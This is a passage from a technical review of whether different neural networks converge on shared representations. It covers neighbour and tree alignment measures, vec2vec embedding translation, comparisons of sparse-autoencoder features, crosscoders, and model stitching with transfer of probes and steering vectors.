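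They therefore propose that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, and call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours. The test used language models from 2023 or earlier, so it can't show whether today's much larger models have converged further.

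*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the reported alignment may partly reflect random or spurious correlations. The shuffling test largely rules out chance, because neighbour agreement is far higher than in shuffled data. But the test can't show whether the neighbours agree because both models represent the same thing.

### Connections and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. It points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either change could explain the difference in results.

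You et al. therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses each model's *minimum spanning tree*, which connects all the inputs with the least total distance, like the shortest road network that connects every town in a country. For n inputs the tree has n − 1 connections, and the score is the fraction of them that appear in both models' trees. Two unrelated trees have about 2/n of their connections in common, or 0.2% for 1,024 inputs.

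After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance on this measure, and the scores generally rose with model size. Their rank correlation with the neighbour scores was 0.968.

You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. They scaled each model's distances to a common size and gave every shared connection the weight

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models. A smaller τ makes the test stricter.

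| Strictness | Weight if one length is 10% greater | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the test becomes stricter, because the weights shrink. The more informative results are that the local and global scores fall at almost the same rate, and that the rise with model size flattens in both. They differ clearly only in the strictest tests. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs were still above chance for neighbours, compared with 40.2% for trees.

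Both teams find that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together but not on the exact distances. They disagree about whether this agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The tree is only partial evidence that it does, because the tree always connects each input to its nearest neighbour, and these connections make up at least half of it. Much of the tree score therefore measures local agreement again, which may help explain the correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues accept that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

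### How neighbours can agree when distances don't

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that each input has a few attributes, which are the same for every model. A model gives each attribute a direction and an importance. An activation is the sum of the directions of the input's attributes, each multiplied by its importance, plus noise. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two activations depends mainly on the attributes the two inputs share.

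Bangachev and colleagues proved that inputs with many shared attributes are close together in any model whose noise is low and whose attribute directions are nearly perpendicular. The exact similarities can vary with the importance each model gives to each attribute. Suppose photograph A shows a dog, snow and a ball, B shows a dog, snow and a sledge, and C shows a dog, a sofa and a lamp. If a model gives every attribute an importance of 1, the dot product of A and B is 2 and that of A and C is 1. If another model gives dogs an importance of 2, a shared dog adds 4 to the dot product instead of 1, so the dot products are 5 and 4. B is closer to A than C is in both models, but the ratio of the two similarities is 2 in the first model and 1.25 in the second.

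A test of this idea used 30 representations of images and text. Sparse autoencoders extracted features that should be closer to the shared attributes than the original activations are. Neighbour agreement was usually higher for these features than for the original activations, especially between image models and text models. Most of the exceptions were pairs of models for the same kind of input.

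Another test examined noise, which should be greater in a model's representations of rare words because they appear less often in its training data. Representations from language models and text embedding models did match less closely for rare English words, and the decline roughly followed the usual statistical rule that errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples. The models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones.

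### vec2vec

Shared structure would be more useful if it let us translate between models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied *text embedding models*, which turn a whole text into a single activation, called an embedding, that search systems can store and compare. Suppose an attacker steals a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced the embeddings. If the attacker could translate the embeddings into the space of a known model, they could use existing tools to recover information about the texts.

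Their method, *vec2vec*, learns from two collections of embeddings, one from each model, with no text in common. An input adapter, a small network specific to model 1, takes an embedding u into a shared latent space. A network that serves both models processes it there, and an output adapter turns the result into an embedding for model 2:

translation of u = B₂(T(A₁(u))).

A₁ is the input adapter, T the shared network and B₂ the output adapter. Replacing B₂ with B₁ takes the embedding back to model 1. Training combines four goals:

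- *Adversarial matching*: another network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
- *Reconstruction*: an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- *Cycle consistency*: an embedding translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged.
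- *Geometry*: the dot product of two embeddings should be the same before and after translation.

Each goal allows some wrong translations. Adversarial matching makes the translated embeddings look right as a whole, but individual texts could be in the wrong places. A translator that swapped texts about sport with texts about music, and swapped them again on the way back, would be cycle consistent. The geometry goal rules this out unless the swap preserves all the similarities. If the cloud of embeddings had an exact automorphism, meaning a rearrangement that preserved every similarity, no combination of these goals could detect a translator that applied it.

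When translating in one direction between two models, vec2vec found the right text 91% of the time. Its accuracy fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the geometry objective, the cycle-consistency objective or the adversarial training in the shared space.

### How accurate the translations are

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages, drawn from search questions and Wikipedia answers. They translated new embeddings and looked for the closest match to each among 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the closest match comes from the same text as the translated embedding. Guessing would give about 0.01%.

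For comparison, the researchers tried several forms of optimal transport, including the Gromov-Wasserstein method used to match colours between groups of people. These methods had an easier task because they received embeddings of the same texts from both models and only had to pair them.

The last column is for mini-vec2vec, a separate method. The ranges cover every translation direction among the five text models, or between those models and CLIP.

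| Test | vec2vec | Optimal transport | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models built on different base models | 82–100% | 0% | 96–100% |
| Models built on the same kind of base model | 99–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweets, different base models (only 800 candidates) | 53–100% | 0–1% | Not tested |
| Medical records, different base models | 1–60% | 0–2% | Not tested |
| From a text model to CLIP | 0–35% | 0% | Not tested |
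| From CLIP to a text model | 0–72% | 0% | Not tested |

The second row is weak evidence for translation. Three of the models descend from the language model BERT, and their embeddings are so compatible that using them unchanged gives 99% to 100%. The first row is much stronger evidence, because its unchanged embeddings give 0%.

Translators perform worse on medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, and with CLIP, which learned partly from images. Training is also unreliable. In a test with 15 random starts, only three translators between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, compared with 14 for related models. Jha and colleagues therefore trained several translators and kept the best. Accuracy also depends on the amount of data. In one direction of translation, it was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the source model but 1% with 10,000.

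### A near-rotation is enough

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or outperformed vec2vec in almost every translation direction, using a linear map that is close to a rotation. Because vec2vec's adapters are nonlinear, its success had left open the possibility that it worked by distorting one space to fit another.

Dar's method first subtracts each model's average embedding and scales all embeddings to the same length. It then sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and matches the cluster centres across models using only the similarities among each model's own centres. Clustering leaves 20 items to match instead of thousands. The method repeats the clustering and matching 30 times to reduce the effect of bad matches.

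The method uses the paired centres as landmarks and describes each text by its similarity to every landmark. These descriptions can be compared across the two models. Each text is temporarily paired with the average embedding of the 50 texts in the other model whose descriptions are most similar to its own. The method then fits a rotation to these pairs, applies it to the embeddings, finds better partners and fits the rotation again. The final map is only approximately a rotation because it averages successive rotations.

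Dar used 60,000 sentences, including 8,192 for testing, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Training vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar's method needed 30 clusters instead of 20 for one pair of models, and some runs for that pair still ended at about 90% accuracy.

Optimal transport probably scored zero because it searched for a match among thousands of texts, whereas Dar's method succeeded by matching a few stable landmarks. Both methods start from the models' internal similarities, so the zeros don't mean that those similarities lack the necessary information.

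The colour experiments left open whether ordinary inputs have near-symmetries that would defeat blind matching. For these collections of questions and encyclopedia passages, the overall arrangement is irregular enough to determine the correct map, at least between text models.

### Blind matching of images and words

Matching images to text is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested 32 vision models and 27 language models. They averaged the embeddings of many images for each class, such as "cat" or "airplane", and did the same for several text descriptions of each class. They then matched the image classes to the text classes using only the distances between classes within each set, without any image-text pairs.

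With ten classes, a computer can find the best-scoring pairing exactly. The best vision model correctly matched as many as 80% of the classes in one set of images and 100% in another, compared with 10% by chance. The search method mattered here too. In one ten-class test, an optimal transport program never found the best-scoring pairing and matched 33.5% of the classes correctly, while the researchers' program always found it and matched all ten.

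For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct labels to select classes whose distances agreed especially well across images and text. Some of these sets allowed accurate matching with up to about 40 classes, but accuracy fell as more classes were added. A random set of 40 classes would probably do worse. The obstacles they name include symmetry and abstract concepts that appear only in text.

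They also built an image classifier without any labelled images. It clusters images and blindly matches the clusters to class names. Its best average accuracy was 51.1% on ten classes, well above chance but far below that of ordinary classifiers.

Jha and colleagues translated a text model's caption embeddings into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 images. The right image was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings. The search relied indirectly on paired data, because CLIP learned from images paired with captions.

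### Why translation doesn't need matching distances

These translations are compatible with the evidence against global convergence. Gröger and colleagues asked whether vision and language models become more similar as they improve. Two text models can be similar enough to translate between without any such trend, and they are more likely to be similar because both represent text. In comparisons by Bangachev and colleagues, pairs of text models agreed much more than a text model and an image model did.

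A translation can also be inaccurate and still pick out the right text. After Dar's method removed each model's average, the cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one averaged between 0.49 and 0.71. A cosine of 0.5 means the two arrows are 60 degrees apart, but that is much closer than random arrows usually are in a space with 768 dimensions, where their cosine is usually within about 0.04 of zero. Real texts resemble one another more than random arrows do, which makes the margin smaller, but evidently it is still large enough to pick out the right text in most cases.

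Top-1 accuracy therefore depends on which embedding is closest. Stretching some directions or adding noise to all of them would lower a strict measure of distance agreement long before it changed the closest match. The Aristotelian hypothesis also describes agreement about which embeddings are closest, although the evidence for it comes from image-text and video-text pairs.

### Single concepts in a translated embedding

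We could also use a near-rotation between two text models to transfer a probe for harmful requests from one to the other. But as with the maps that CCA and Procrustes fit, we can't use it to identify which directions represent concepts.

Jha and colleagues tested whether translated embeddings still revealed a text's topic or the diseases it mentioned. For each embedding, they found the closest embedding of a topic or disease name in the target model. For tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct for 24% to 37% of embeddings translated between different base models, compared with 24% to 34% of the models' own embeddings, so translation lost little of this information.

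One test on medical records checked whether the ten disease descriptions closest to a translated embedding, out of 2,673, included a correct one. They did for 9% to 36% of translations between different base models, compared with 76% to 100% for the models' own embeddings. Translation lost most of the information this test can detect, although some diseases remained recognisable even though their names never appeared in the translator's training data.

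Medical records are unlike the training texts and similar to one another, so finding the right one may depend on small differences. Such differences rarely matter in a pool of varied questions and answers. If a translator lost the difference between "the treatment is safe" and "the treatment is not safe", top-1 accuracy on 8,192 unrelated passages would hardly change, because few of them have such a close counterpart. A pool of paired texts that differ only in the concept of interest would reveal the loss.

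## Do two models contain the same individual features?

Researchers can extract candidate features from each model, usually neurons or the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and try to pair them. They need this step because a map between two models' activations doesn't show which directions are concepts.

### Pairing neurons

In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether different networks learn the same representations, a possibility they called convergent learning. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched a collection of vision models for shared neurons.

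One way to pair neurons is to run the same inputs through both networks and correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Suppose two networks with three neurons each give these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If we start with the most similar pair, A1 and B1, then A2 is left with B2 and A3 with B3, and the correlations add up to 1.70. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a higher total of 2.25. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying every possible pairing. It returns a pairing even for unrelated networks, so researchers also have to check how similar the paired neurons are.

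### When the same position means the same role

Neurons in the same position usually have different roles in two training runs, so averaging the two networks' weights can change the output even when both networks compute the same function. Suppose one cat detector has a fur neuron followed by a whisker neuron, with readout weights (1, 2), and another has the same neurons in reverse order, with readout weights (2, 1). Both give a score of 5 to a photograph with fur 3 and whiskers 1. In the averaged network, each neuron computes half the fur plus half the whiskers, which is 2, and the readout weights are (1.5, 1.5), so the score is 6. The averaged network also gives 6 to a photograph with fur 1 and whiskers 3, which both original networks score as 7.

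Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if performance stays good along the straight line between their weights. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The average of two ordinary networks performed badly, but it performed much better when the researchers first reordered one network's neurons to match the other's. Two training runs with the same architecture therefore seem to learn largely corresponding neurons.

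Bürgin and colleagues also studied networks in which position can determine a neuron's role. Some weights are fixed during training at random values that are the same in every run, which makes certain functions easier for each neuron. A neuron can still take over another's role, but this requires larger trained weights, and training tends to favour small ones. Pairing neurons by position worked almost as well as the best possible pairing when the fixed weights were large, but not when they were zero, even though each neuron was still wired differently from the others.

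The data matter too. In networks with 64 neurons and large fixed weights, averaging lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points when the inputs varied in 32 dimensions, but by 46.4 points when they varied in only two. In two dimensions, the fixed parts of some neurons are nearly the same, so those neurons can easily swap roles. Large fixed weights help make neurons identifiable, but they also limit which features a network can learn.

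### Comparing two dictionaries

Because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, much of the recent work compares SAE features instead. An SAE turns an activation h into a list of feature values z and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The matrix W₁ is the encoder and W₂ is the decoder. The function σ leaves most feature values at zero. The common *TopK* type, for example, keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared difference between h and ĥ small. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. If the fur feature is 3, the whisker feature is 1 and all others are 0, then ĥ is three times the fur direction plus the whisker direction plus the constant b₂.

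The order of the features is as arbitrary as the order of neurons. But if two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, their directions use the same basis, and we can compare them by cosine similarity. A common rule counts two features as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, meaning their directions are at most about 46 degrees apart. Random directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to occur by chance.

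Cosine similarity can't be used to compare SAE features from two different models, because the models' bases differ. Researchers can instead compare the features' activations on the same text. Even then, the features may differ because the models differ or because SAEs give different results each time they are trained. To tell these causes apart, we need to know how closely the features match when two SAEs are trained on the same model.

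### Two autoencoders on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

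By this rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some unshared features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other SAE, with an alignment of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE can miss a concept that another would find. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

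Agreement was even lower when Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (*PHYSSAE*, 2026) trained SAEs on small networks that solve physics equations. Only 1% to 2% of the paired features had a cosine above 0.7. These SAEs could not meet the conditions that make a sparse dictionary unique. They used at least 77 features per input on average, so any 154 feature directions would have to be linearly independent, but a layer with 128 neurons allows at most 128 independent directions.

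### Ninety-six autoencoders

A comparison of two SAEs can't distinguish a feature that nearly always returns from one that happened to return once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. They took one as a reference and calculated for each of its features

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs that contain a match) / 95,

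where a match is a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Features returned at an average rate of about 0.75. About 52% were *stable*, with a rate of at least 0.95, 10% were *unstable*, with a rate of at most 0.05, and the other 38% were in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues didn't also require the encoder weights to match.

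Stable features matter more to the model's predictions than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing stable features still worsened the reconstruction and the next-word predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which had only a slight effect.

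Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

Reproducibility also depends on the type of SAE. All four types in this table used about 60 features per input.

| Type of SAE | Variation in activations it reproduces | Stable features | Unstable features |
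|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on feature values | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (each feature learns its own threshold) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types with more stable features reproduced the activations less accurately. With ten times as much training data, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable.

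Combining several SAEs avoids the trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After a little more training, it reproduced activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler remedy, a small penalty on large weights. On Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of working features common to three SAEs from under 2% to about 35%, but it left about 90% of the features unusable. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare their SAEs with ones that were small from the start.

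### The same plane with different axes

The other SAEs may still capture what an unstable feature represents, using different directions to describe the same part of activation space. Suppose three concepts in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activation (0.7, 0.7) could mean that the third concept is present, or that the first two are each present with the value 0.7. Two SAEs could learn different directions in this plane and reconstruct the activations about equally well.

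Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations with 32 dimensions. They created 100 features, 80 with directions spread throughout the space and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different random starts recovered the 80 features almost perfectly every time. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly, although they occupied a similar subspace in each run. Sparse dictionary theory predicts this failure because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

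In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupy less of the activation space than the stable ones. By one measure of effective dimension, they use 59% to 65% of the dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also describe the unstable features of other SAEs well. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial test, because even two random subspaces that each cover 60% of a space overlap a great deal. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable features may have another cause.

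If their explanation is right, the features of two SAEs can span the same subspace even when the individual features don't match, so researchers could still match the subspaces.

### Plausible features in an untrained network

Researchers often judge features by automatic explanations. One language model describes what a feature responds to, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that features from SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can also receive plausible explanations. This can happen because even an untrained transformer gives each token its own vector, so a feature can respond reliably to one word even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

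Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2. The explanations could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which explanation scores alone would not have done reliably.

A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model learned a feature, so finding features with the same explanation in two models is poor evidence that they learned the same concept. If both models have a feature for percent signs, that may only be because both received text containing them. A fairer test would be whether the features of two trained models match each other better than they match those of an untrained model.

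### Matching autoencoders across models

In 2024, Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues studied *universal features*, which are features that different language models share. Both teams used separately trained SAEs and paired features whose activations rose and fell together on the same text. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that this method finds partners for only a minority of features.

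Ognev and colleagues then measured how much of the mismatch could come from the SAEs. They used Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, four language models from different developers with one to two billion parameters each. For each feature in one SAE, they found the most strongly correlated feature in another. Several features could share the same partner, so the features appear to match better than they would under one-to-one pairing.

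| What they compared | Median correlation with the best match |
|---|---|
| Single coordinates of two models' activations | 0.14 |
| Features of SAEs on two different models | 0.45 |
| Features of two SAEs on the same model | 0.77 |

The score of 0.45 is well above the level for raw coordinates. It should be compared with 0.77 rather than 1, because 0.77 is the best result the method achieved even when both SAEs were trained on the same model. That figure comes from only one pair of SAEs, trained on Qwen3.

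The remaining gap could exist even if both models represent the same concepts. An SAE minimises squared error, so it concentrates on the directions in which activations vary most. If one model stretches some directions more than the other does, its SAE may learn different features, although linear probes could read the same concepts from both models.

### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* avoids matching features afterwards by training one dictionary on both models at once. Each feature has a single value for a given piece of text, but a separate decoder direction in each model. To find out whether a feature belongs to both models, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

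relative norm = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both reconstructions. A value near 1 means it belongs mainly to model A, and a value near 0 means it belongs mainly to model B. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this measure to successive stages of a language model's training.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). They point out that the training objective favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

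The researchers therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The design found more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false alarms too. In the real models, the reserved features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The researchers chose the number of reserved features in advance, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ.

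*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that crosscoders count too many features as shared. It compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Classified by relative norm, 18,940 features were shared and 910 belonged only to the mixture-of-experts model. But many of the shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models, some of them exactly opposite. The paper suggests that standard crosscoders overestimate shared structure when two models' activations differ substantially.

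Comparing a feature's directions in two models is weak evidence about whether the models share it. If their bases differ, even a perfectly shared feature can have a cosine of zero or −1 between its two directions. A more informative test is to calculate the feature's value from each model separately and check whether it responds to the same text.

Claims about exclusive features also need a control. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, describes one that trains a second crosscoder on data with shuffled labels, so there are no real differences to find. The original crosscoder passes only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the shuffled one. A similar control for two models would be to train a crosscoder on one model and a rotated copy of it, since any exclusive feature would then be an error.

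### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features for their four models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. The models divide text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in another. The researchers therefore compared activations only at points where all four models had processed exactly the same text.

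The dictionary uses 128 features at each point. During training, it selects them using all four models together half the time and one model alone the other half. The features calculated from one model must also help reconstruct the activations of the other three.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. When each model selected features independently, the median correlation between models was 0.79, about the same as for two separate SAEs on one model. On average, all four models selected the same 59 of the 128 features, compared with about 3 by chance.

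Part of this agreement comes from the training objective. In an earlier version of the experiment, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when the researchers no longer required one model's features to reconstruct the others. To get evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of features, they also used representational similarity analysis to compare how the feature directions are arranged inside each model. The score was 0.31, compared with 0.00 after shuffling the features, so the arrangements are related but far from identical.

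The shared dictionary is compatible with the low score of 0.45 for separate SAEs because each model has many dictionaries that work about equally well, and joint training can select one that suits all four models. The experiment shows that the same features can describe all four, but not that SAEs trained separately would find them.

A linear map between the models explained 61% of the variation in another model's activations, while the shared features explained 73%, so the map can't fully account for the result. The comparison slightly favours the shared features because their reconstruction also used information about the overall size of the other model's response.

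Ognev and colleagues also tested models that had played no part in creating the dictionary. They kept the original models' encoders and decoders fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each added model. Qwen3.5, which has a partly different architecture, reached a median correlation of 0.78 with the original models. This makes it less likely that the features are specific to the four original models.

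Few features appeared to belong to just one model. Across 100,000 points in the text, all four models regularly used 10,776 features, two or three used 1,650, and only one used 1,144. The remaining 19,190 were too rare to classify. These categories depend on how much text the researchers examine. Of the features that seemed specific to one model after 20,000 points, only 22% still did after 100,000, and 36% turned out to be shared.

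Shuffling the features rules out agreement by chance, but not agreement that arises only because the models read the same words. Fewer than 2% of the features responded to just one token, so simple word detectors can't explain most of the result. Adding an untrained model to the dictionary would test this more directly, because it would show how much agreement is possible without learned concepts.

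Ognev and colleagues also tested whether a single description of each shared feature was accurate for all four models. The description passed their threshold for clarity in only 10.6% of the feature-model pairs they tested. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4% to 10%. For most shared features, researchers can therefore show that models respond to similar text but can't yet say clearly which concept the feature represents.

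## Does a matched concept do the same job in both models?

Two features can respond to the same text and still affect their models' outputs differently. Similar activations show that both models track a property, but not that both use it to produce their outputs. To test that, researchers have to change a model's activations, or put part of one model inside another, and measure the effect on the output.

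### Tracking a property without using it

Suppose the cat detector has a third neuron that rises with the amount of grass in a picture, and the next layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe could detect grass perfectly from this neuron, but doubling the neuron's value would leave every cat score unchanged. Another network might have a matching grass neuron, perfectly correlated with this one, that raises its cat score because cats in its training photographs often sat on grass.

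*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a causal claim about a feature requires an intervention on it. Tsatsos, for example, ran no causal test, so the probes that kept working in retrained models show only that those models still track harmfulness. The result of an intervention can also depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that deleting a token's feature can matter under one type of SAE, while another type's feature for the same token in the same model is redundant.

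Even when a model uses a concept, the best direction for reading it may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose neuron 1 encodes the sum of fur and brightness, and neuron 2 encodes brightness alone. The best fur probe has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting neuron 2 removes the brightness. But pictures with and without fur differ on average only in neuron 1, so the direction that changes fur alone is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activations would also lower the brightness.

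A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors for truthfulness, setting their strengths so that each disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probe shifted the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the *mean difference*, the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

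### Joining two half-networks

Stitching, which Godfrey and colleagues used on image classifiers, goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. With a learned map T between the two half-networks, it computes

output = late_B(T(early_A(x))).

Both halves stay fixed, and T is usually affine. In 2021, Bansal et al. and Csiszárik et al. found that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy. Both groups took this as a sign that successful networks learn functionally similar representations.

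Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, object to the usual way of fitting T, *task loss matching*, which trains T to make the stitched network give the right labels. Suppose the stitched network uses nearly all of A's layers, so that photographs of each category already form a tight cluster. T then only has to send each cluster to some activation that B's late layers label correctly, which may be unlike any activation B itself produces. The alternative is *direct matching*, which uses no labels and fits T to bring T(early_A(x)) as close as possible to early_B(x).

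Balogh and Jelasity trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They checked how often each method picked the right layer as the most similar. The right layer is the layer itself within a single network, and the layer at the same depth between two networks of the same design.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
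|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Task loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself, so a stitched network's high accuracy is weak evidence that the two representations match.

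Direct matching can be too strict, since it penalises differences that B's late layers ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) treats the two methods as opposite extremes, because direct matching checks only the activations at the join and the other method checks only the final output. A stitch may also work in only one direction. If A represents fur and whiskers but B represents only fur, A can supply everything B needs, but B can't give A's late layers information about whiskers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires a working map in each direction.

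### From small models to their larger relatives

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used direct matching to connect small language models with larger ones from the same family. They fitted affine maps in both directions on 180,000 web texts, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it. When GPT-2 small fed the late layers of GPT-2 medium, the prediction error was 3.08, close to the small model's 3.07 but worse than the larger model's 2.77. For Gemma 2, the stitched model's error was 3.28, worse than both the 2B model's 2.52 and the 9B model's 2.36.

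The same maps can carry a whole SAE. We take the large model's activation down to the small model, apply the small model's SAE, and take the result back up. If the downward map is Dh + d and the upward map is Uh + u, these steps combine into a new SAE for the large model:

z = σ(W₁Dh + W₁d + b₁)

ĥ = UW₂z + Ub₂ + u

The transferred SAEs left 39% to 52% of the variance in the larger models' activations unexplained, compared with 11% to 21% for the original SAEs in the smaller models. One reason is that a transferred SAE can only read from and write to as many dimensions as the small model has. Transferred SAEs are still useful as a starting point for further training, which in the Pythia models reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

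Chen and colleagues also transferred probes and steering vectors. On eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia 70M were about as accurate on Pythia 160M's translated activations as probes trained on Pythia 160M itself. The steering vectors were meant to make Gemma 2 answer in another language on 163 prompts that didn't ask for one. Without steering, at most 1% of answers were in the target language.

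| Target language | Gemma 2 9B with its own vector | Gemma 2 9B with the 2B model's vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The French result shows that a transferred vector can work better than the model's own. Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web texts, so the failure with Greek may come from fitting the map on too little Greek rather than from a difference between the models. When the 9B model's Greek vector was transferred to the 2B model, it produced Greek in 48% of answers.

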